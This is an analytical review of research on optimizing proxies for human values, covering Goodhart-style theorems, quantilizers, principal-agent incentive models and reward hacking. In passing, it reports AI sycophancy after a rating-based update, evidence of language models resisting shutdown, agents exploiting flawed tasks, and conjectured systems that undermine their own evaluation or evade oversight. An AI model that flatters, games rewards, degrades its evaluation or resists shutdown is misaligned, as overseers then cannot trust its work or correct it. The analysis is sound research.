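Neth also extends the argument to proxies that merely correlate with what people want. Suppose people care only about health and the proxy is step count. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use true utility, so it still applies if steps and health compete for the same resources. The optimizer then drives health to its minimum, however closely steps tracked health beforehand.

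### How much a proxy costs

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that same final value. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. (If several states maximize the proxy, Neth suggests using the worst of them.)

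In the happiness example with a lower bound of 0, the ideal loss is 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2).

These measures help to decide when a proxy is worth using. Working out what really matters and pursuing it uses up some value, and Neth shows that this still beats maximizing the proxy as long as the amount used up is no more than the ideal loss. If that amount is 3 in the happiness example, the best choice in a world at (2, 2) is to maximize happiness and accept the small gain. In a world at (3, 3), it is best to change nothing, because even the perfect outcome is only 0.64 better than the current one.

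### Checking Actual Balance in a real case

Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first its research becomes more successful, but eventually the department floods the journals with variations on the same paper. The significance of its papers is an unmeasured attribute. Actual Balance holds if the department is better today than it could ever be with significance at its minimum, however many papers it published.

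Neth finds this plausible, and it is plausible for significance. But checking the condition means judging a hypothetical, because nobody can observe the best possible department that publishes only insignificant papers. The judgment is easiest when the minimum is fatal, as with air without oxygen, which no amount of GDP makes up for. It is much harder for something like content diversity, where people disagree about how much revenue or engagement would make up for losing it.

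Technology can also change the answer. Suppose the budget in the happiness example grows while the world is still at (3, 3). Once the budget passes 65, a world with no beauty can have more than 6 units of happiness, and Actual Balance fails. By then the ideal loss has grown from 2.4 to about 4. Hanson expects this kind of future, where life gets better, but by less than it could. If beauty can fall to −10, however, the budget has to reach about 65,500 before the final state is as good as (3, 3). So the dispute between Hanson and Christiano depends partly on how far the unmeasured attributes can fall compared with how much richer AI makes people.

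Some indirect evidence favors Actual Balance. Neth appeals to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that people shouldn't remove a fence until they know why it was put there. The world is probably somewhat balanced already because people have spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm that infers what a person values from the state that person leaves behind. In one simulation, a robot is told to reach a door, and a vase stands in the way. The vase is intact even though a person called Alice has been walking around the room, so the algorithm infers that she cares about it, and the robot goes around it.

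The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go. Its survival then gave no evidence about her wishes, and the robot broke it. In another simulation, Alice had used up one of two batteries to keep a toy train running, and the algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The present state can therefore show that people value something they have worked to protect, but it does not reliably show how much they value it. It may provide no evidence about things that were never under threat, and a powerful new optimizer could threaten many of those things.

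*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a reason to expect that even untouched parts of the world suit people. Humans evolved to need the amount of oxygen that was already in the air, though nobody chose it. This makes large changes in any direction more likely to be bad, but it still doesn't establish Actual Balance for any particular attribute.

To refute Actual Balance for an attribute, a critic has to describe a feasible world that people would prefer to the present one even though that attribute is at its minimum. Data alone can't settle this dispute, but it is clearer than one about whether values will "slowly decline".

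### Neth's doubts about updating the proxy

Neth presents these results as a dilemma for anyone who makes decisions by maximizing a function. A function broad enough to capture everything people value is too complicated to write down, and a narrower one is a proxy that eventually does harm. Neth applies this to cost-benefit analysis, effective altruism and policies that aim only at raising GDP. Neth thinks AI makes the problem worse because training applies so much optimization pressure and a single system can affect the whole planet.

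Requiring an AI system's preferences to be consistent in the decision-theoretic sense doesn't help, because a proxy maximizer already meets that requirement, no matter which proxy it maximizes.

Neth doubts that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's combined remedy solves the problem, partly because people may be unable to measure every attribute, work out the sensitivities or hold everything else fixed. Neth also objects that the guarantee assumes compactness, but this is the least serious doubt. Squashing true utility multiplies every sensitivity at a given state by the same number. Their order doesn't change, so the person would choose the same attributes and the robot would make the same trades. The other doubts are about what people can know and control, so changing the mathematics would not remove them.

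### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People build the best proxy they can and let the optimizer run. If true utility starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. Early stopping in reinforcement learning is a similar idea.

The rule works well in the happiness example if the optimizer uses up idle resources before it cuts beauty. From (2, 2), it can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which takes true utility from 4 to 6. Any further gain in happiness requires cutting beauty and lowers true utility, so people stop. If they then make beauty the proxy, true utility rises to its maximum of 6.64. An optimizer that cut beauty first could lower true utility from the start, so the rule doesn't guarantee any improvement.

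OpenAI followed roughly this rule in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and encourage their anger and doubts. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the company's standard tests generally looked good and a small trial suggested users liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the test and trial results.

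Stopping worked in that case because the harm appeared within days and the old version was still available. But OpenAI's measures had been misleading, and the only warning before the release was an informal impression that was easy to overrule. The cause was also hard to identify because the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that they may have caused the problem together.

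Neth expects both difficulties to be common. True utility may depend on things nobody can measure, so people may not know whether it is rising or falling. The effects of a proxy may also take time to appear. Suppose the optimizer in the happiness example has reached (4, 2) and starts cutting beauty by 0.1 a month, while people notice each change 20 months late. By the time they see the first sign of decline, beauty is at 0 and true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25.

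In Neth's model, the optimizer causes every change. But true utility might fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile rival while optimizing the proxy does some good, and stopping the optimization would then make things worse. Neth compares the final state with the starting state, so a system that slowed a decline would count as harmful. Marklund and colleagues handle this better by defining catastrophe relative to what would have happened if nobody had deployed the AI system. Their comparison is harder to use, however, because what would have happened without the system is harder to observe than the starting state.

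Stopping also requires that an AI system let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still considers this problem easier to solve than designing the ideal proxy for every situation.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for limiting in advance how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate beforehand the point at which a proxy becomes harmful. They think waiting for signs of trouble is too risky, since a capable system might evade oversight before anyone reacts. But not knowing where that point is also makes it hard to know where to set the limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable limit exists in their model. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry about what people want, some proxy of that kind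 improves on the starting point if the optimization is weak enough, though the proof doesn't establish how weak it must be.

Neth's results concern only the long run, and Neth says that describing the short run would require more assumptions about the optimizer's path. Even when Actual Balance holds, optimizing the proxy may do good for most of that path. If the optimizer starts at (3, 3) and uses idle resources first, true utility stays above 6 until happiness reaches 4. By then the optimizer has made 80 percent of its total progress on the proxy.

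## Proxies that omit nothing but weigh values wrongly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and Neth's conditions apply mainly to subset proxies. Cross and colleagues study whether measuring everything would be enough to prevent harm. In their model, researchers train an AI agent once, check that its goals are close to people's, and then let it optimize the world without further correction. Cross and colleagues try three definitions of "close", and a harmful proxy can pass the check under each of them.

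### Optimizers and η-catastrophic proxies

The model starts with a probability for every state the world might end up in. An *optimizer* with power k shifts probability towards states with high proxy scores. At k = 0, the probabilities don't change. As k rises, the expected proxy score never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches that maximum.

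The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × proxy score), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Another optimizer might always choose the highest-scoring state as soon as k is above zero.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if optimizing it without limit brings expected true utility to η or lower, for every optimizer and every starting distribution that rules nothing out. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest possible true utility.

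The term can sound worse than what it describes, because η may be any level below the best one possible. A proxy that takes people from 5 to 8 is 8-catastrophic if they could have had 10. The definition can also be too lenient. If a proxy ranks a wonderful state and a terrible one joint first, few people would want to optimize it, but it doesn't count as catastrophic because some optimizers would settle on the wonderful state.

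### One wrong score at a railway junction

In the simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, and true utility and the proxy each assign every state a score from 0 to 1. The check limits the share of states on which the two disagree. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning slows a train, and the trains crash if both turn.

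| Switches | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct for three of the four states, but a powerful optimizer will crash the trains. Suppose, for illustration, that a Boltzmann optimizer starts with a 1 percent chance of a crash and a 33 percent chance of each of the other three states.

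| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

At first the optimizer mostly moves probability away from needless turns, which helps. Later it can gain little except by moving probability from the best state to the crash. Someone who tested the agent only up to k = 10 would see an improvement.

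If people give no state a perfect score of 1 and don't value all states equally, there is always a catastrophic proxy with only one wrong score. A check can therefore rule out every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no errors. Checking every setting might be feasible for two switches, but 20 switches have more than a million settings.

Perfect states make the check easier to pass safely. If people scored the straight route at 1 instead of 0.9, the crash could at most tie with it, because no score can exceed 1. A catastrophic proxy would then have to get both states wrong. In general, if true utility takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must get every perfect state wrong as well as a terrible one.

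### A spike too thin to find

The second setting replaces the list of states with a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both functions are continuous and take values from 0 to 1. The check now allows small errors everywhere and larger errors in a small share of randomly sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass no matter how strict these limits are.

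The proof builds one. Suppose a state is a number x between 0 and 1, true utility is also x, and the check ignores errors of up to 0.1.

1. Copy true utility, but raise any value below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower any value above 0.95 to 0.95. This creates errors of at most 0.05, which the check ignores.
2. At x = 0, the worst state, add a narrow spike that rises to 1. This is now the proxy's only maximum.
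3. Somewhere else, add a narrow dip to 0, so that the proxy still covers the full range.
4. Make the spike and the dip narrow enough to satisfy the check.

If the spike is 0.001 wide, a test of 1,000 random states has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A spike must be thinner to pass a stricter test, but an unlimited optimizer will still find it.

Cross and colleagues admit that this proxy is "not particularly natural", and in one dimension it does look contrived. In many dimensions, though, a harmful region can be rare without being so narrow. A ball of radius 0.1 fills only about one four-billionth of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Random testing would almost never land in the ball, even though the proxy could rise fairly gently towards its center.

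Limiting the *largest* error would work much better than limiting how often errors occur. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.1, the state it ranks highest has a true utility within 0.2 of the best. But sampling cannot establish such a limit by itself, however many states are sampled, because a spike in the error could lie between them.

### Right attributes, wrong weights

The third setting is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's because true utility again rises with each of a finite list of attributes. The check guarantees that the proxy also rises with each attribute, so it is a tradeoff proxy and can differ from true utility only in how it weighs the attributes.

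The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on this frontier has a true utility of η or less (Theorem 6.1).

At any point off the frontier, some attribute can rise without lowering the others, which would raise the proxy. So every tradeoff proxy reaches its maximum on the frontier, and true utility can't end up below its lowest value there.

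The other direction requires showing that, for any chosen frontier point, some tradeoff proxy scores it above every other feasible state. With two attributes, states with the same proxy score form a contour line. No feasible state has more of one attribute than the chosen point and at least as much of the other, so a contour line can bend almost at a right angle at that point and touch the feasible states nowhere else. All other feasible states then score lower.

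Take two attributes, a and b, neither of which can be negative, with a² + b² at most 1. True utility is 2a + b. The frontier is a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the final states are as follows:

| Function optimized | Final a | Final b | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (true utility) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| a + 2b | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| a + 10b | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.1a³ + b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
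| b alone (a subset proxy) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy 0.1a³ + b rises with both attributes, but optimizing it does as much harm as leaving a out. Near a = 0, raising a increases the proxy so little that even a tiny loss of b outweighs the gain. Measuring every attribute therefore limits the loss without removing it, and in the worst case is no better than measuring only some of them.

The starting state also matters. Optimizing a + 2b from (0.5, 0.5), where true utility is 1.5, raises true utility even though the proxy is 1.79-catastrophic, but optimizing a + 10b from the same state lowers it.

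Total catastrophe requires the worst feasible state to lie on the frontier. This can happen only if no feasible state has less of one attribute than that state and no more of any other. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted rhombus that meets this condition, but they don't consider it a natural shape. Other unusual shapes make every tradeoff proxy safe. For example, if a and b could each reach 1 independently, every tradeoff proxy would be highest at (1, 1).

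### How wrong the weights have to be

The theorem covers every tradeoff proxy, including some with very strange weights, so it doesn't show how much harm a modest error would do. Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) gives some idea. True utility is x + y, the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and beauty can fall to −10 here. Suppose the proxy gives happiness too much weight.

| Weight on happiness : beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | True utility |
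|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 : 1 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 : 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 : 1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 100 : 1 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| Beauty omitted | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

If the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, optimization still helps as long as the relative weight is wrong by less than a factor of four. Hanson expects roughly this future. Even a weight of one percent on beauty prevents most of the loss from omitting it.

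Much of this tolerance arises because each additional unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. When every unit takes the same amount, nothing stops the optimizer from putting everything into one attribute. In Neth's example, with the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and true utility x + 2y, optimizing the proxy 1.1x + y puts everything into x and yields a true utility of 5, when the maximum is 10.

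### From possible to likely

The three results show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that under a strict check the most natural proxies would be well aligned. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a prior, meaning a probability for each proxy that training might produce.

A simplicity prior is an obvious candidate because machine learning tends to favor simple functions. It gives more probability to functions that shorter programs can compute. But the length of a program depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). A follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, shows that this choice can make catastrophe as likely or unlikely as one wants.

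For example, suppose a machine reads the first ten bits of a program. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest normally. Otherwise it outputs a specific catastrophic proxy. A random program then produces that proxy at least 99.9 percent of the time, although the machine can still compute anything. If the machine outputs a harmless proxy instead, a random program produces a catastrophic one at most 0.1 percent of the time.

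The argument shows that an appeal to simplicity can't settle the question without facts about a particular training method. It gives no reason to think catastrophe is more likely, because nobody trains AI systems on a machine rigged like this. One commenter on the post doubted that simplicity was the right assumption, since a function learned from a huge dataset may be about as complex as the data.

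Marklund and colleagues avoid needing a prior over proxies by treating people's true preferences as random. They ask how much information about those preferences any safe proxy must contain. The minimum is D/p, where D is how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by optimizing a random objective, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome specified in advance. A smaller p raises the minimum because the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unreachable.

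Whether the minimum is prohibitive depends on the case. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.01 for the random objective and p of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a modern training set. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent that runs a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

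An error that ordinary training tends to make would be more direct evidence about likelihood, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proposes one. In its example, Alice dislikes the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables, and so value a means as if it were an end.

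Their formal example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant means worth −1 and a valuable end worth M. An agent must pass through the means to reach the end, and afterwards it returns to waiting. Suppose M is 50 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 100 steps on average and earns 49, or 0.49 per step. If the proxy scores the means at +1 instead of −1, the cycle earns 0.51 per step on the proxy, but staying at the means forever earns 1. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and true reward falls to −1 per step, the lowest possible.

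A common method of learning from human comparisons can produce this mistake. It assumes that people judge only what they see in a short clip, but they may also consider what the clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on single steps, the method then learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. In the three-state example, optimizing this learned proxy leads to the worst outcome when M is large enough. They have not proved a similar theorem for complex environments, but the example shows that a plausible training process can produce a disastrous proxy without a contrived spike.

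The effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how common extreme errors are, as well as on the source of the errors. Maier and colleagues discuss models in which a proxy score is the true score plus a random error. Strong optimization remains useful if extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest proxy scores increasingly come from errors.

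### Optimizing less

Cross and colleagues conclude that safety should not rely only on checks before deployment, and they suggest AI designs that limit optimization, such as *quantilizers*. They think such systems might be easier to correct when someone finds an error, whereas a maximizer could try to prevent the correction. Their theorems cover only the limiting case of unlimited power, so they support the worry about maximizers but don't show how well a quantilizer would perform.

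Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10 percent can raise the expected cost to at most ten times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent can raise it to at most a hundred times. These limits hold because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

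In the railway junction example, the base distribution is again 1 percent crashes and 33 percent for each other setting. A quantilizer that picks from the top 34 percent goes straight 33 times out of 34 and crashes once, for an expected true utility of 0.87. With the top 10 percent, the crash rate rises to 10 percent and expected true utility falls to 0.81. With the top 1 percent, the trains always crash. The method's safety therefore depends on disasters being very rare in the base distribution.

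MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are another weakness. If human dispatchers cause one crash in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of their actions could cause one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash over 1,000 independent decisions would be 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the humans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) finds that quantilization's guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee holds when the proxy may greatly overstate how good an action is but can't greatly understate it. When understatement can be unlimited but overstatement can't, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. When both can be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

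Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the proxy was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an optimizer learned to lean until the robot fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers in all three tasks. But only the strictest quantilizer did substantially better than imitating the human demonstrations, and only in the robot task. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

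## Effort diverted from unmeasured tasks

A quantilizer limits harm by weakening the optimizer. Economists studying human workers had earlier arrived at a related remedy, weakening the reward. Their models also include a person who chooses what to reward, knowing how the worker will react. The theorems above mostly leave this person out.

### Why so many jobs pay a fixed wage

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure results. Economists call the person who wants work done the *principal* and the person hired to do it the *agent*. In most earlier models, the agent had one task, and the main argument against paying for results was that workers dislike pay that depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks. Their leading example was a proposal to pay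 teachers based on test scores, which critics said would draw effort away from teaching curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

In the model, the principal can measure some tasks, with some error, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. The agent then divides effort among the tasks as he prefers, which the principal anticipates when setting the bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working, up to a point, so an agent on a fixed wage does some work and is willing to divide it as the principal asks.

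Suppose a teacher is content to work 20 hours a week for a fixed wage, and the value of the work is the hours spent on tested work multiplied by the hours spent on untested work, as in the opening example. The head teacher asks for 10 hours of each and gets a value of 100. If the head then adds even a tiny bonus for test results, the teacher earns more from an hour of tested work than from an hour of untested work. The teacher moves all 20 hours to tested work, perhaps adds a few more, and the value falls to 0.

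Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the same result for a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care can't, assuming a job done without any care is worthless. The result holds even if the builder is risk-neutral.

The sudden switch happens because an hour costs the agent the same whichever task it goes to. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for less extreme cases with one measured task (1) and one unmeasured task (2):

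best bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the agent is more averse to risk (higher r) or the measure is noisier (higher σ²).

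If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the measure has no noise, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other. It drops to 0.5 when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and to 0 when the two are equal. If work on one task makes the other easier, as when happy children learn to read faster, C₁₂ is negative, rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one, and the best bonus is above 1.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that job design is another remedy: an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another. They also cite two patterns that fit the model, though other theories could explain them too. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while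 managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay.

This problem can also arise when a task is partly measured. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that pay based on anything other than the principal's objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. How strong the incentives should be depends on how the measure relates to the objective. For instance, a salesperson paid on revenue may work hardest on large orders that earn the firm almost no profit.

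### Wang and Huang's model of reward hacking

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They argue that reward hacking is a structural result of optimization, not a bug that developers can fix, and they start from five assumptions that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

- The quality of a piece of work has at least two attributes.
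- The evaluation covers fewer attributes than there are.
- The AI system's effort responds to the evaluation.
- Total effort is limited.
- Each tool an AI system can use adds at least one attribute, and so do some pairs of tools.

The assumption about tools matters only for a later result. True utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, where attribute i has weight wᵢ. Each attribute depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The AI system behaves as if it maximized a similar sum with different *effective weights*:

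- for a measured attribute, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unmeasured attribute, (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the attribute's weight in the evaluation. The *alignment gap* λ ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how much the evaluation, rather than what people want, drives the system's behavior.

In Proposition 1, Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured attribute gets less effort than it would under the ideal plan, and that true utility is lower than it could be. They divide each attribute's effective weight by its true weight, which gives 1 − λ for every unmeasured attribute and more for every measured one. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change the allocation of effort, so only the differences between these ratios matter, and effort moves away from the attributes with the lowest ratio. The proof assumes that the ideal plan puts some effort into every attribute. If one measured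 attribute were so valuable that it deserved all the effort, the system would follow the ideal plan.

### How much is lost

In a simple example, two tasks each have a true weight of 1 and produce output equal to the square root of the effort spent on them. The total effort budget is 100 units. The evaluation covers only one task, with a weight of 1. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the measured task and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. For square-root outputs, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the measured task gets 80 units and the unmeasured task gets 20.

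| Alignment gap | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 | 23% |
| Near 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 29% |

The unmeasured task can lose nearly all its effort, but the total loss never exceeds 29 percent. The total is the sum of the two outputs and neither can be negative, so the measured task always contributes something. If the outputs were multiplied instead, as in the school example, the 80/20 split would lose 20 percent and the 100/0 split would lose everything.

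These losses are relative to the ideal plan. Proposition 1 doesn't establish that anyone ends up worse off than before, and the example suggests that people end up better off as AI systems become more capable. If the budget grows from 100 to 400 while the gap stays at 0.5, true utility doubles from 13.4 to 26.8, and output on the neglected task doubles too. The loss also doubles, from 0.73 to 1.45, which is the proportional scaling Hanson expects.

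A widening gap could reverse the trend in unmeasured effort. If the gap also rose from 0.5 to 0.9, unmeasured effort would fall from 20 to about 4, but true utility would still rise to 21.9.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective weight to true weight the *distortion index*. They propose that developers calculate it for every attribute before releasing a system, to predict which attributes the system will overdo and which it will neglect. They use it to explain flattery, which evaluators tend to overrate, and needlessly long answers. Researchers had documented both problems before the index existed, so explaining them is a weak test of the index.

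Whether an attribute gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang instead treat 1 as the break-even point, above which an attribute gets too much effort. But in the worked example with a gap of 0.5, the measured task has an index of exactly 1, and its effort still rises from 50 to 80. Their claim that a higher index means more effort is true only if the attributes are equally valuable. An attribute worth ten times as much as another can get more effort even if its index is half as large.

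A more serious limitation is that all unmeasured attributes have the same index, 1 − λ, so developers can't use it to tell which of them will suffer most. Developers also have to think of an attribute before they can calculate anything about it. Wang and Huang suggest finding the evaluation's weights by differentiating the reward model, the learned function that scores a system's answers during training. But a reward model takes text as input, so its derivatives don't show how much it rewards honesty until someone can measure honesty in the text.

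Nobody appears to have tested the index on a real model. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, includes a measure with the same name but calculates it from how well a set of test questions covers each attribute. Nadaf proposes a good experiment, which is to deliberately leave one attribute out of the evaluation, calculate the index, train a system against the resulting reward model, and see whether the predicted attribute gets worse. Nadaf had not yet run it.

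### More tools, less coverage

Proposition 2 is about AI systems that use many tools, such as search engines and code interpreters. Suppose each tool adds one attribute to evaluate, whether the system used it correctly, and each pair of tools adds another, whether the system passed results between them correctly. Ten tools give 55 attributes and 100 tools give 5,050. If developers can check five attributes per tool, the share of attributes they can check falls from 91 percent to 10 percent. Wang and Huang prove that this share approaches zero as tools are added if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, assuming a minimum cost for checking each attribute.

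They then conclude that reward hacking gets worse "without bound", but this doesn't follow, because it relies on distortion always growing as coverage shrinks, which Proposition 1 doesn't prove. Suppose there are a large number of equally valued attributes, again with square-root outputs, an evaluation weight of 1 and a gap of 0.5. The loss is about 5 percent when the evaluation covers half of the attributes, but only 0.5 percent when it covers one in a hundred. Each measured attribute gets four times as much effort as an unmeasured one, but when so few are measured, they divert little of the total effort.

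The conclusion is more plausible for a system that gives almost no weight to anything except its score. With a gap of 0.99, the loss rises from 29 percent to 80 percent as coverage falls from one half to one in a hundred, though it can't exceed 100 percent in this example.

Counting attributes also doesn't show how much each one matters. If most pairs of tools rarely affect the result, checking the most important tenth of pairs might protect most of the value.

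Someone could also object that a single judge can score the whole job without listing its attributes. Wang and Huang reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback and leaves everything else uncontrolled. This reply fails in their own model, where true utility is itself a single score and a system rewarded with it would divide its effort perfectly. An evaluation that compresses many attributes into a few numbers may still reflect all of them. If it does, it is a tradeoff proxy, and the question is how well it weighs them.

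Wang and Huang make the testable prediction that giving the same model more tools will make its work worse on attributes nobody evaluates. The nearest evidence is indirect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI agents exploit flaws in their tasks more often as the tasks get harder and require more steps.

### An unproved capability threshold

So far the AI system has not tried to influence how its work is evaluated. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would also put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. A weak system gains more from ordinary work. As its effort budget grows, ordinary work brings diminishing returns, and at some point undermining the evaluation gains it more. Wang and Huang haven't shown in general that there is a single threshold, because the advantage could switch back and forth between the two as the budget grows.

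Wang and Huang also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable system leaves people worse off in absolute terms. This would be much closer to Christiano's slow decline than Proposition 1 is, since more effort did good there despite the distortion. But the argument assumes that the evaluation never covers more as the system becomes more capable. They think this is plausible because complex work is harder to judge, but the model leaves out the possibility that evaluators could also use better AI systems.

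### Do AI systems behave like the agent in the model?

Wang and Huang assume that effort on one attribute doesn't improve another. They accept that this isn't always true, since careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so effort aimed at a measured attribute can also improve an unmeasured one. They argue that such links reduce the distortion but don't remove it unless every unmeasured attribute is perfectly tied to measured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for stronger links, including tasks that make each other easier.

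The fixed effort budget matters more. Employers pay bonuses partly to get more work done, which is possible in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but in Wang and Huang's model the reward only shifts effort between tasks. If the reward also raised total effort from 100 to about 111, the 80/20 split would be as good as the ideal plan was with 100.

Without that benefit, the best evaluation weight in the worked example is as close to zero as possible, because the system already partly shares people's goals and would divide its effort almost equally if left alone. This is an extreme form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives. It is poor advice for AI developers, because they use rewards to give systems many of their abilities and goals in the first place.

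The remaining assumption is that an AI system acts *as if* it maximized the weighted sum. Wang and Huang don't claim that it calculates this sum, and they suggest checking whether its choices are consistent enough to fit such a description. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) ran a related test with a two-agent text game. An agent can earn a reward by answering its own question, or pay a fee to learn which option is dangerous for its partner. Malenfant scripted the partner and varied both the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward. With a fee of 0.10, a purely self-interested agent would pay only if its share was above 45 percent.

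GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.03 or less. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 kept paying more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 paid in 98 percent of the cases where doing so cost it more than it gained, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Its explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the partner. The assumption that an agent maximizes its own payoff therefore fits some models well and others badly. However, Malenfant's game involves doing a costly favor for someone else rather than dividing effort among one's own tasks.

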